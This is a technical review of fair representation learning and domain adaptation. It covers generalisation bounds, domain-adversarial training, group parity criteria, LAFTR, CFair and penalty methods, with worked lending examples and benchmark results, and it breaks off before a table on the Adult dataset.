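# Group parity criteria in representation learning for domain adaptation

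## What do domain adaptation and group parity ask of a representation?

In machine learning, domain adaptation means training a model on labelled data from one setting, called the source domain, and using it in another, called the target domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on a large labelled collection of current users' email and then used for a new user. People mostly agree on what counts as spam, but the new user's mail looks different from the training data.

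Group fairness starts from a different concern, that a model serves people of one sex or race worse than people of another. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs does not prevent this. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) blame redundant encodings, meaning that other features, taken together, often reveal the attribute.

A lender's decisions illustrate both problems. The input X is a loan application, the label Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and A is the applicant's group. An encoder g turns the application into a list of numbers, the representation Z = g(X), and a classifier h turns Z into a prediction Ŷ, here approve or refuse. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, point out that every predictor fits this chain from X to Z to Ŷ, even a linear one, whose encoder passes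 the input through unchanged. If the encoder discards information, no classifier that uses only Z can recover it. A property of Z therefore constrains every classifier later applied to it, which is why both fields work on the representation.

### How the data can change

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between domains, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, when the lender expands from a city into farming country, it sees many more applicants with irregular incomes, but applicants with any given file repay as often as before.

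Label shift is a change in the base rate (the share of people whose true label is positive) while the distribution of inputs within each label class stays the same. For example, a recession lowers the share of loan applicants who would repay, but repayers' applications look the same as before, and so do defaulters'.

Under conditional shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. For example, if a new law makes it cheap to default on a debt, borrower files that used to indicate a safe loan no longer do.

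The names of these shifts vary from paper to paper. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) calls the last of these concept shift, and defines covariate shift by the change in inputs alone. It also lists two shifts that involve the sensitive attribute. In demographic shift, the groups' shares of the population change, as when the lender's new market has twice as many applicants from one group. In dependence shift, the link between group and label changes, as when a factory closes and repayment falls in one group only. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies a closely related case, label shift that occurs separately within each group.

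That paper also describes the data usually available. The source has labels, but the target may have only inputs and group membership, because labels cost money or arrive late. A lender, for example, learns who repaid only after the loans have run for years. Adaptation without any target labels is called unsupervised domain adaptation, and the theory below is mostly about that case.

### What limits the error in the target

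With no target labels, nobody can measure the target error directly. Ben-David and colleagues bound it instead. Fix a class H of classifiers, for example all linear ones. For every classifier h in H, leaving aside a term that shrinks as the samples grow,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ.

The source error can be measured from the labelled data. The term d is a divergence between the two domains' inputs. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and half of d is the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If the source error is 0.10, half the divergence is 0.15 and λ is 0.05, the target error is at most 0.30.

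The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the best joint classifier. First, the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. Second, that disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher in the target than in the source. Third, the disagreement rate in the source is at most the sum of the source errors of h and h*. Together, these steps show that the target error of h is at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

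A simpler version, the H-divergence, is twice the largest difference, over classifiers in H, between how often a classifier outputs 1 in one domain and in the other. Ben-David and colleagues show that it can be estimated by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The estimate uses the share of source inputs that the classifier assigns to the target plus the share of target inputs that it assigns to the source. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, call such a sum of false positive and false negative rates the balanced error rate (other authors halve it). If B is the lowest balanced error rate that any classifier in H reaches on the two samples, and H contains the reverse of each of its classifiers, the H-divergence between the samples is 2(1 − B). This is 0 when no classifier in H beats random guessing (B = 1) and 2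 when one separates the samples perfectly (B = 0). When H contains every possible classifier, half the H-divergence is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Only λ escapes measurement, since it depends on target labels. Everyone who relies on the bound is assuming that λ is small.

### Domain-adversarial training

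The bound suggests finding features on which the source error is low and the two domains are hard to tell apart. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) turns this strategy into an algorithm that trains three networks at once: an encoder, a label classifier and a domain adversary, which receives Z and outputs the probability that the input came from each domain.

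1. The encoder computes features for some labelled source inputs and some unlabelled target inputs.
2. The label classifier predicts Y from the source features, which gives a label loss. The target inputs add nothing here, as they have no labels.
3. The adversary predicts the domain from the features of both sets, which gives a domain loss.
4. The label classifier's parameters move so as to lower the label loss, and the adversary's so as to lower the domain loss.
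5. The encoder's parameters move so as to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

The encoder and the label classifier minimise (label loss − w × domain loss), while the adversary maximises the same expression. The weight w sets how much alignment matters relative to source accuracy. After training, the encoder and label classifier make predictions in the target domain without the adversary.

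Standard software only lowers losses, so the encoder's half of step 5 looks awkward to program. Ganin and colleagues solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the features forward unchanged. On the way back, when the software computes how each parameter affects the loss, the layer multiplies the signal by −1. The adversary still learns to separate the domains, but the encoder learns to make them harder to separate. Without the sign change, training would push the encoder towards features that separate the domains better.

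In a small demonstration, the source was a pair of interlocking half-moons with 150 points in each class, and the target was a fresh, unlabeled sample of the same shape, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source well but got part of the target wrong. The adversarial version, with the same architecture, classified both without error. This case is favorable because a modest rotation leaves a rule that works for both samples. Ganin and colleagues add that, for the theory to carry over, the adversary's class of functions has to include the label classifier's. A weak adversary's failure to identify the domain is little evidence that the representation no longer contains domain information.

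Alignment can also fail when the adversary is arbitrarily strong. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere is right on every input, so λ is 0. Suppose an encoder adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both domains are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence between them is zero and no adversary can do better than guessing. But source inputs in the upper half of that interval have label 1 while target inputs there have label 0, and the labels are reversed in the lower half. Any output at a given point is therefore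 wrong in one of the domains, so the two error rates always sum to 1 and λ has risen from 0 to 1. A classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input.

(A warning on vocabulary: Zhao and colleagues use "conditional shift" in that paper for a change in the inputs within each label class, which is not the sense given above.)

### Five parity criteria

Group fairness has several quantities that one might want to be equal across groups, rather than a single target error to bound, and the choice matters a great deal. For each criterion, the parity gap is the difference between groups in the quantity that should be equal.

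Demographic parity holds when the prediction is independent of the group. For yes-or-no predictions, this means every group receives positive predictions at the same rate, and the gap is |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections that go back to earlier work by Dwork and others. First, a lender could approve the creditworthy applicants in one group and randomly chosen applicants in the other, and still satisfy the criterion if the approval rates match. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on one group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor.

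Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds as an alternative, which requires the prediction to be independent of the group given the true label. True positive rates and false positive rates must both match across groups, so there are two gaps to report. A perfect predictor always meets this criterion. They also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only that true positive rates match, so it covers only people with the favourable label. In lending, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, and nothing is required for those who would default. Some later work uses "equal opportunity" for equal false positive rates, so it is worth checking which rate a study means.

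Accuracy parity requires the same error rate in every group. It does not distinguish between kinds of error, so a model that wrongly refuses people in one group and wrongly approves people in the other can satisfy it.

Predictive rate parity reverses the conditioning. Among people who get the same prediction, the chance of a positive label must be the same in every group, so an approval or a refusal carries the same information about everyone. For models that output a score, Zhao and Gordon distinguish this from calibration, which holds when 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. Predictive rate parity requires only that the rate be the same in every group, so it can hold even if 60% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive in each group.

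All five criteria are what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of label, group and prediction. An auditor can therefore compute every gap from a table of counts, without knowing how the model works. But a gap depends on the population as well as the model, so it may differ on another population. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) criticizes the usual definitions for assessing fairness on one fixed data distribution.

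### The lender's numbers

Suppose 60% of applicants in group 0 and 30% in group 1 would repay a loan. The lender's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. If each group has 1,000 applicants, the classifier approves 480 of the 600 in group 0 who would repay and 80 of the 400 who would default. In group 1, it approves 240 of the 300 who would repay and 140 of the 700 who would default.

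| Criterion | Quantity compared | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share approved | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Equal opportunity | true positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Equalized odds | true and false positive rates | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0, 0 |
| Accuracy parity | error rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Predictive rate parity | share of the approved who repay (precision) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
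| | share of the refused who would have repaid | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

So the same classifier is fair by three of the criteria and unfair by the other two. Applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. But group 1 gets far fewer loans overall, and more than a third of its loans are not repaid, compared with one in seven in group 0.

Accuracy parity holds here partly because the false negative and false positive rates both happen to be 0.2. A group's error rate is its base rate (the share of repayers) times the false negative rate, plus the share of defaulters times the false positive rate. When those two rates are equal, the mix of repayers and defaulters doesn't affect the error rate. If the true positive rate rose to 0.9 in both groups, equalized odds would still hold, but the groups' error rates would become 0.14 and 0.17.

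When both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, the approval gap is the difference between those two rates (0.6) times the difference in base rates (0.3), or 0.18. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if the features match across groups within each label class, the demographic parity gap of any classifier on them is at most the gap in base rates. When base rates differ, theorems show that in most cases no classifier can close all the gaps at once.

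### From domains to groups

The adversary's label in domain-adversarial training does not have to be a domain. If the label is the group A instead, the same three networks learn features from which the adversary cannot predict the applicant's group. This is adversarial fair representation learning. Edwards and Storkey (2015) introduced it in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, within months of the work by Ganin and colleagues that they named as their inspiration. They remarked that the values of a sensitive variable can be thought of as domains, but left the study of that relationship for another paper.

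They did carry over the part of the theory that matters most here. The demographic parity gap of a classifier, measured on a sample, is at most half the H-divergence between the two groups' features, provided that the classifier belongs to H and H contains the reverse of each of its members. This holds because any classifier that approves one group more often than the other is already a crude detector of group membership, and the best detector in H does at least as well. In terms of the balanced error rate, the gap is at most 1 − B. If the best adversary in H has B = 0.95, no classifier in H can have a gap above 0.05. A known gap also limits B. Suppose we use the lender's classifier to detect group membership, guessing "group 0" for everyone it approves and "group 1" for everyone it refuses. The guess is wrong for 44% of group 0 and 38% of group 1, so B is at most 0.44 + 0.38 = 0.82, which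 is 1 minus the gap of 0.18.

Other work from the same time connected the two problems without an adversary. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, trained a model to keep information about the label while removing a variable s from the features, using a statistical penalty on the difference between the feature distributions. They wrote that this gives a fair representation if s is a sensitive attribute, and domain adaptation if s is a nuisance such as the domain. They tested fairness on data about credit ratings, incomes and hospital stays, and adaptation on Amazon product reviews. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, later put both problems in one mathematical framework, where a variable A can be a protected attribute or the index of a domain. More recently, *FAST-CAD* (2025),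 on stroke diagnosis, presents fair representation learning as domain-adversarial training with demographic attributes as the domains.

The swap does change the goal. Domain adaptation uses alignment to achieve low target error, so some remaining divergence is acceptable if that error is low. In fairness, alignment is itself the goal, and achieving it gives demographic parity, the criterion that the lender's otherwise even-handed classifier fails. Ben-David's bound still holds with one group as the source and the other as the target, but it is useful only if λ is small, which now means that a single classifier can predict accurately for both groups.

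The two problems also differ in which labels are available. Adaptation usually has to do without target labels, whereas a lender's records typically show who repaid in both groups. An adversary for fairness can therefore compare the groups separately among repayers and among defaulters, which an adversary for unlabelled domains cannot do. Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018), in *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, describe how researchers after Edwards and Storkey used labels to reach criteria other than demographic parity. Beutel and colleagues showed the adversary only people with the positive label, and Madras and colleagues gave it the label as well as the features.

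## How is a representation trained to meet one parity criterion?

In 2013 Zemel and colleagues proposed the first method for learning fair representations, which targeted demographic parity. *Adversarial Stacked Auto-Encoders for Fair Representation Learning* (Kenfack, Khan and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as mapping people's data to new points, called prototypes, to remove any dependence on the sensitive attribute. Edwards and Storkey's method also targets demographic parity, because its adversary receives everyone's features and nothing else. Any difference between the groups helps the adversary tell them apart, including a difference in how many people would repay a loan, so the encoder has to hide that difference too.

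To train for equalized odds, the adversary predicts a person's group separately among repayers and among defaulters, so it can't use the difference in repayment rates between groups. The encoder can then keep the information about repayment. For example, the lender's classifier approves group 0 more often overall, so its decisions give some clue to a person's group. But it approves repayers at the same rate in both groups, and defaulters too, so its decisions don't help an adversary that looks at only one label class at a time.

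### LAFTR

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) built a family of training objectives on this idea in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* and named the method LAFTR. They imagine a data owner who sells representations to companies that will train their own classifiers. Some companies care only about accuracy, and others may want to discriminate. During training, a classifier stands in for the first kind of company and an adversary for the second.

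There is also a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input X from the representation Z and the group A. The encoder, classifier and decoder minimise

α × label loss + β × reconstruction loss + γ × adversary's score,

while the adversary maximises its score. Training alternates between the two sides: the first three networks take a step with the adversary fixed, then the adversary takes a step with the others fixed. The reconstruction loss matters when the representation will serve other tasks later. Without it, the encoder tends to throw away whatever has no bearing on the current label.

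Edwards and Storkey had already used these four parts. What Madras and colleagues changed was the score. For demographic parity it is

1 − (average error on group 0) − (average error on group 1).

The adversary outputs a number between 0 and 1, and its error is the distance from the true value of A. This error is averaged within each group, so a small group counts as much as a large one. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1. For yes-or-no guesses, the score is 1 − B, where B is the balanced error rate.

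For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the label Y. Its score is then 2 minus the sum of four averages, one for each combination of group and label. Dropping the averages for one of the labels gives the score for equal opportunity.

| What the adversary receives | Averages in the score | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Z | one per group | demographic parity |
| Z and Y | one per group and label | equalized odds |
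| Z and Y | one per group, label 0 only | equal false positive rates |
| Z and Y | one per group, label 1 only | equal true positive rates |

Madras and colleagues use the third row as their version of equal opportunity, so their results under that name concern false positive rates.

Earlier adversaries used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, averaged over the whole dataset. Madras and colleagues give an example in which such an adversary can miss a large disparity. Scaled up to 1,000 people, their example has 950 in group 0 and 50 in group 1. The representation is a single bit, which is 1 for 30 people in group 0 and 20 in group 1. Someone with a 1 is still more likely to belong to group 0, so the cross-entropy adversary guesses group 0 for everybody, and its guesses show no difference between the groups. Yet a classifier that approves everyone with a 1 approves 3% of group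 0 and 40% of group 1. An adversary trained on the group-normalised score guesses group 1 whenever the bit is 1, and scores 0.37, which equals the difference between the two approval rates.

The example perhaps overstates the problem. The cross-entropy adversary assigns group 1 a probability of 3% for one value of the bit and 40% for the other, so training still pushes the encoder somewhat to remove the bit. But the adversary's success is no longer linked to the parity gap.

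### Why the adversary's score bounds the gap

Edwards and Storkey's argument, which uses the classifier itself as a detector of group membership, applies to demographic parity without change. Equalized odds requires one more step, because the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate can have opposite signs.

Suppose a classifier approves 85% of repayers in group 0 and 75% in group 1, but 15% of defaulters in group 0 and 25% in group 1. Each gap is 0.10. An adversary can use these decisions to guess each person's group. Among repayers, it guesses group 0 for the approved and group 1 for the refused. It misclassifies 15% of group 0 and 75% of group 1, so its error rates add up to 0.90. Among defaulters, it makes the opposite guesses and has the same error rates. Its score is 2 minus the sum of all four error rates, or 2 − 1.80 = 0.20, which equals the sum of the two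 gaps. The best adversary scores at least 0.20, so its score is an upper bound on that sum.

The same construction works for any classifier on Z. Within each label class, the adversary outputs either the classifier's decision or its opposite, whichever is right more often. This rule can differ between classes only because the adversary receives the label as input.

An adversary given only the decision and the label has a best possible score equal to the parity gap, so training against it amounts to adding the gap to the classifier's loss. An adversary that also has access to the representation Z can score higher. To counter it, the encoder has to remove the information that any classifier could exploit, including classifiers that haven't been trained yet. However, only the best adversary's score is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the parity gap, and a network that falls short of the best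 can score below the true gap.

### Adult and Heritage Health

The Adult dataset describes more than 40,000 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Madras and colleagues trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained a new classifier on its output using fresh data and no fairness term. They repeated this for each of their three objectives at a range of γ values. At small gaps, the objective designed for a criterion tended to give the best accuracy for a given gap on that criterion. The demographic parity score also tended to do better than cross-entropy. At larger gaps the ordering was inconsistent, which they attributed to the instability of adversarial training.

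Madras and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether parity carries over to new tasks. They used the Heritage Health dataset, which contains insurance claims and physician records for over 60,000 patients. The original label was whether a patient's Charlson index, an indicator of the risk of death from existing illnesses, was above zero. The sensitive attribute was age, split at 70. They trained the encoder with the equalized odds objective and set α to 0, so the Charlson label affected training only through the adversary. On the frozen features, they then trained a classifier for each of the ten most common medical condition labels, none of which they had used to train the encoder. Each label records whether the patient filed a claim for that condition during the year.

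The table gives the average equalized odds gap over the ten conditions, where the gap is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates.

| Model | Average gap | Conditions on which it was fairest |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on the raw data, no fairness term | 0.26 | 0 |
| Features from an ordinary network | 0.24 | 1 |
| Features from a network with a gap penalty | 0.23 | 1 |
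| Features from an adversary that receives only predictions and labels | 0.25 | 1 |
| LAFTR | 0.16 | 7 |

LAFTR was only marginally less accurate than the other transferred models. The two fairness methods that acted on predictions alone did hardly better than no fairness method, which is good evidence for applying the adversary to Z. But LAFTR still had a gap of 0.44 on one condition, compared with 0.51 for the model trained on raw data.

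The theorem does not explain this success, because it bounds the gap only for the label that the adversary received, the Charlson index. Equalized odds for a different label is a separate condition. A more likely explanation is that the encoder removed some information about age in general. A separate network guessed the age group correctly for 76.1% of patients from LAFTR's features, and for 78.4% to 78.7% from the other transferred features. Always guessing the larger age group would be correct for about 74%.

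One way to remove more information about the group is to apply an adversary at several layers. Kenfack and colleagues trained an encoder against one adversary, fed its features into a smaller second encoder, and trained that against another. On Adult, the demographic parity gap of a logistic regression was 0.53 on the raw data, 0.51 with one adversary and 0.21 with two, while accuracy fell slightly. These figures need some caution because they fixed the fairness weight at 1 without tuning, and a single adversary with a larger weight might have reduced the gap further. The raw gap of 0.53 is also surprisingly large for Adult, where the base rates of men and women differ by only 0.20.

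### CFair: one adversary for each label class

In LAFTR, a single network has to learn the comparison among people with label 0 and the comparison among people with label 1. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao and colleagues gave each class its own adversary and called the method CFair. The encoder and the classifier minimise

B(label) − λ × [B₀(group) + B₁(group)].

B(label) is the classifier's balanced error rate in predicting Y. B₀(group) and B₁(group) are the two adversaries' balanced error rates in predicting A among people with labels 0 and 1, respectively. The adversaries are instead trained to minimize their own errors. If even the best possible adversaries do no better than chance, the features have the same distribution across groups within each class, and every classifier on those features satisfies equalized odds.

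The first term is the larger departure from LAFTR, which trains its classifier on ordinary cross-entropy. On Adult, 24.6% of people earn more than $50,000. A classifier that predicts a low income for everybody has an error rate of only 24.6%, but its balanced error rate is 1, no better than chance. Ordinary training on such data tends to produce few false positives and many false negatives. The group with more high earners then has the higher error rate, even if equalized odds holds. Balancing the two kinds of error counteracts this. Zhao and colleagues prove that under equalized odds, a small balanced error rate keeps the groups' error rates close together.

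Error rates are hard to minimise directly because they change in jumps as parameters change, so Zhao and colleagues replace them with weighted cross-entropy. The false negative rate is the share of all people who are false negatives, divided by the share of people with label 1. Cross-entropy (with logarithms to base 2) is never smaller than the count of errors, so dividing each class's cross-entropy by that class's share gives an upper bound on its error rate. In practice, each person is weighted by the inverse of their class's share. On Adult, the weight is about 4.1 for high earners and 1.3 for everyone else. The adversaries need weights too. Women are about 15% of the high earners, so the adversary for that class weights each woman between five and six times as much as each man.

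Zhao and colleagues compared CFair with LAFTR, Edwards and Storkey's method, an unconstrained network, and CFair-EO, a variant that uses balanced error only for the adversaries. All shared the same basic architecture.

On Adult, CFair's error gap fell almost to zero at the largest weight, λ = 1,000, while every other method's was around 0.12. CFair, CFair-EO and LAFTR all reached small equalized odds gaps, and Edwards and Storkey's method was best on demographic parity, as its objective would suggest. But CFair clearly lost accuracy. Balanced error gives the 24.6% in the smaller class as much total weight as everyone else, which raises total error.

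The second dataset, COMPAS, contains records on criminal defendants. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and the sensitive attribute is race. The classes are nearly equal in size (46.7% reoffended), and so are the groups, though 40.0% of white defendants and 52.9% of Black defendants reoffended. Balancing the errors changes little on data like these. All the methods lost some accuracy as λ rose, but CFair lost the least, and it reduced the error gap, the equalized odds gap and the demographic parity gap.

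CFair-EO reduced the equalized odds gap on Adult more than LAFTR did, even though its adversaries use cross-entropy, the loss that Madras and colleagues had argued against. This is consistent with their one-bit example, where the adversary guessed wrong because of the size of group 0. With CFair's weights, a cross-entropy adversary would put the chance of group 1 at 93% for people whose bit is 1, and guess correctly. Madras and colleagues had also conceded that their absolute-error score can be hard to optimise by gradients. Having two adversaries probably helped too, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the weights.

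### Penalties instead of an adversary

Adversarial training is unstable partly because each side keeps changing in response to the other. The alternative is to choose a formula for the distance between the groups' features, compute it on each batch, and add it to the loss. As before, comparing whole groups targets demographic parity, and comparing groups within each label class targets equalized odds.

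The usual kernel distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel gives each pair of representations a similarity, which is high when they lie close together. The squared MMD is the average similarity within group 0, plus the average within group 1, minus twice the average between the groups. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same. Louizos and colleagues used MMD as their penalty. According to *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018), it matches the moments of the two distributions (means, variances and so on) while letting individual representations differ. Deka (2022), in *MMD-B-Fair*, instead looks for features on which an MMD-based statistical test cannot tell the groups apart. This is harder than making such a test more sensitive, because the threshold for declaring a difference behaves in a complicated way. Deka avoids this by computing the test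 on blocks of data, where the statistics are simpler.

A representation can have a low MMD and still reveal group membership. In the Heritage Health experiment, one version of the model whose adversary received only predictions and labels had an MMD of 0.000034, nearly as low as LAFTR's 0.000027. But a separate network predicted patients' age groups from its features with 78.7% accuracy, the same as from features trained without a fairness term.

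Optimal transport measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. For scores from two groups of equal size, the Wasserstein-1 distance is calculated by sorting both lists, pairing the scores in order, and averaging the absolute differences. Jiang and colleagues minimise this distance between the model's outputs for different groups, according to *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025). Features with many dimensions have no order to sort by, and finding the best pairing takes much more computation. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018) analyses a family of distances that lies between optimal transport and MMD and scales to large datasets.

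Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Making Fair Classification via Correlation Alignment*, borrow a penalty from domain adaptation, where it aligns the covariance matrices of source and target features. They apply it to the model's output probabilities for the two groups. On four datasets they report smaller parity gaps than LAFTR and CFair, and CFair again lost a lot of accuracy. However, the penalty can miss a large parity gap, because it subtracts each group's mean before comparing covariances, and with only two classes that leaves just the variance of one probability. If a model gives a score of 1 to 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, and a score of 0 to everyone else, the variance is 0.16 in both groups, so the penalty is zero even though the demographic parity gap is 0.6. Yang and colleagues also warn that perfect parity at high penalty weights can come from a model that puts everyone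 in the majority class.

Two methods from 2025 use measures that rule out this kind of cancellation. Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, rely on distance covariance, which checks whether people who are far apart in one variable also tend to be far apart in another. It is zero only if the two variables are independent. Their method, FSRL, minimises

−α × dependence(Z, Y) + (1 − α) × dependence(Z, A),

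plus a small term that keeps the features close to a standard normal distribution. The first part rewards "sufficiency", meaning that Z retains everything in X that bears on Y. The second rewards demographic parity. If Y and A are independent, Zhou and colleagues prove that the best representation achieves both at any α. In simulations with 10,000 training samples, α indeed made almost no difference when label and group depended on different inputs. When they shared inputs, raising α lowered the error rate and widened the parity gap.

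Sinigaglia and colleagues compare characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by its average response to waves of different frequencies. Two distributions with the same characteristic function are identical. Their penalty measures how far each group's features are from a standard normal distribution at randomly drawn frequencies, so the groups match each other by matching the same target. The number of frequencies needed grows quickly with the dimension of Z, and they acknowledge that the method may work less well when that dimension is high. A version that needs less computation matches only means and variances. It lets the features contain information about the group, as long as a logistic regression cannot use it.

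### Which kind of method does best?

The benchmark *FFB* (2023) compared gap penalties, a kernel measure of dependence, LAFTR and another form of adversarial training under the same set-up, and found a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The 2025 comparisons tend to favour penalties, at least for demographic parity.

Zhou and colleagues found that FSRL was more accurate than LAFTR at the same demographic parity gap on both Adult and Heritage Health. Changing LAFTR's fairness weight made little difference on Adult, and its accuracy dropped sharply on Heritage Health. In Sinigaglia and colleagues' tests on Adult, LAFTR predicted income slightly better than the characteristic-function method (86.1% against 85.0%). But a network more powerful than LAFTR's training adversary could predict sex from LAFTR's features with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 56.6% for the characteristic-function method.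 On the German credit data, the characteristic-function method was also more accurate than the variational fair autoencoder with its MMD penalty (74.6% against 72.0%) and left less information about sex in the features.

The results on text are less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues predicted people's professions from about 393,000 online biographies, using features from the language model BERT. The gap here is the root mean square, over 28 professions, of the difference between men's and women's true positive rates.

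| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 81.1 | 16.3 |
| FSRL, α = 0.5 | 80.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated linear projection (INLP) | 74.3 | 7.9 |
| Ensemble of adversaries (AdvEns) | 60.2 | 6.1 |

FSRL loses almost no accuracy but leaves most of the gap in place. The adversaries reach the smallest gap but lose 21 points of accuracy, which few users would accept. Linear projection falls in between, and someone who cared a good deal about parity might reasonably choose it. The comparison somewhat disadvantages FSRL, because its penalty targets demographic parity while the table measures true positive rates. Zhou and colleagues leave a version for equalized odds to future work.

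All of these figures come from single test sets or averages, and a method can do well on average while often missing its target. To measure how often this happens, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, trained seven methods on 20 random training sets each, from Adult, Heritage Health and a Californian income dataset. They first tuned every method to keep the demographic parity gap under a chosen threshold on validation data. LAFTR, CFair and two penalty-based methods met the threshold on validation data but frequently exceeded it on test data. Luo and colleagues' own method, FRG, stayed under it in at least 90% of runs. FRG trains a fresh adversary once the encoder is finished and releases the encoder only if it passes a statistical test on held-back data. Failure to generalise is therefore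 not limited to adversarial training, and an adversary may be more useful for testing a finished encoder than for training one.

CFair may have done poorly in that test partly because the test measures demographic parity, while CFair targets equalized odds. A classifier that meets equalized odds still has a demographic parity gap when base rates differ, as they did in the lender example. The base rates in Adult differ by 0.196, so such a classifier could get under the strictest threshold, 0.04, only if its true and false positive rates were within about 0.2 of each other, which would make it barely useful.

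None of these studies compares FSRL, the characteristic-function method and FRG with one another, and each was conducted by people who proposed one of the methods being compared. For demographic parity on tabular data, a penalty now looks like a better starting point than LAFTR. For equalized odds, there is much less evidence for the newer methods, and adversaries that work within each label class, as in LAFTR and CFair, remain the better-tested choice.

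## Which parity criteria can hold together, and at what cost in accuracy?

The lender's classifier has the same true and false positive rates in both groups, yet it approves 56% of group 0 and only 38% of group 1. Suppose the lender equalizes approval rates by leaving group 0's decisions unchanged and lowering the approval threshold for group 1 until it approves 56% of that group too. A true positive rate of 0.91 and a false positive rate of 0.41 give that figure. Of 1,000 applicants in group 1, the lender then approves 273 of the 300 who would repay and 287 of the 700 who would default.

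| | Group 0 | Group 1 before | Group 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Share approved | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Error rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.314 |
| Share of the approved who repay | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Demographic parity now holds, but equalized odds and accuracy parity, which held before, do not. The difference in repayment among approved applicants has grown from 0.23 to 0.37. The lender lends to 33 more repayers in group 1 and makes 147 more bad loans.

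### The price of demographic parity

A better classifier would avoid some of those errors, but not all. Zhao and Gordon prove that under demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

1. Within a group, the approval rate differs from the base rate by at most the error rate. A wrong approval moves the approval rate up by one person and a wrong refusal moves it down by one. The net movement can't exceed the total number of errors.
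2. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same approval rate r.
3. The distance between the two base rates is at most the distance from the first to r plus the distance from r to the second. By step 1, each of those distances is at most that group's error rate.

The lender's base rates are 0.6 and 0.3, so under demographic parity the joint error is at least 0.3, and at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. The adjusted classifier's joint error is much higher, at 0.514, because the original classifier already made mistakes. A lender who knew exactly who would repay could reach the minimum by approving 450 people in each group. It would turn away 150 repayers in group 0, and approve all 300 repayers and 150 defaulters in group 1. Demographic parity and accuracy parity would then both hold, but 15% of the decisions in each group would still be wrong.

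The theorem gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If group 1 made up only a tenth of applicants, the lender's overall error would rise from 0.200 to 0.211, a change the lender would hardly notice if it tracked only overall error.

If the approval rates differ, step 3 includes an extra term, the demographic parity gap. The joint error is then at least the base-rate difference minus that gap. For the lender's original classifier, this lower bound is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12, while the actual joint error is 0.40. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for representations, in which the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions replaces the gap. This version applies to every classifier trained on those features.

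### What happened on Adult

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have the positive label. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict income, then added an adversary trained to predict a person's sex from the last hidden layer. They raised the adversary's weight while keeping everything else fixed. The last column below is the theoretical floor, 0.196 minus the measured demographic parity gap.

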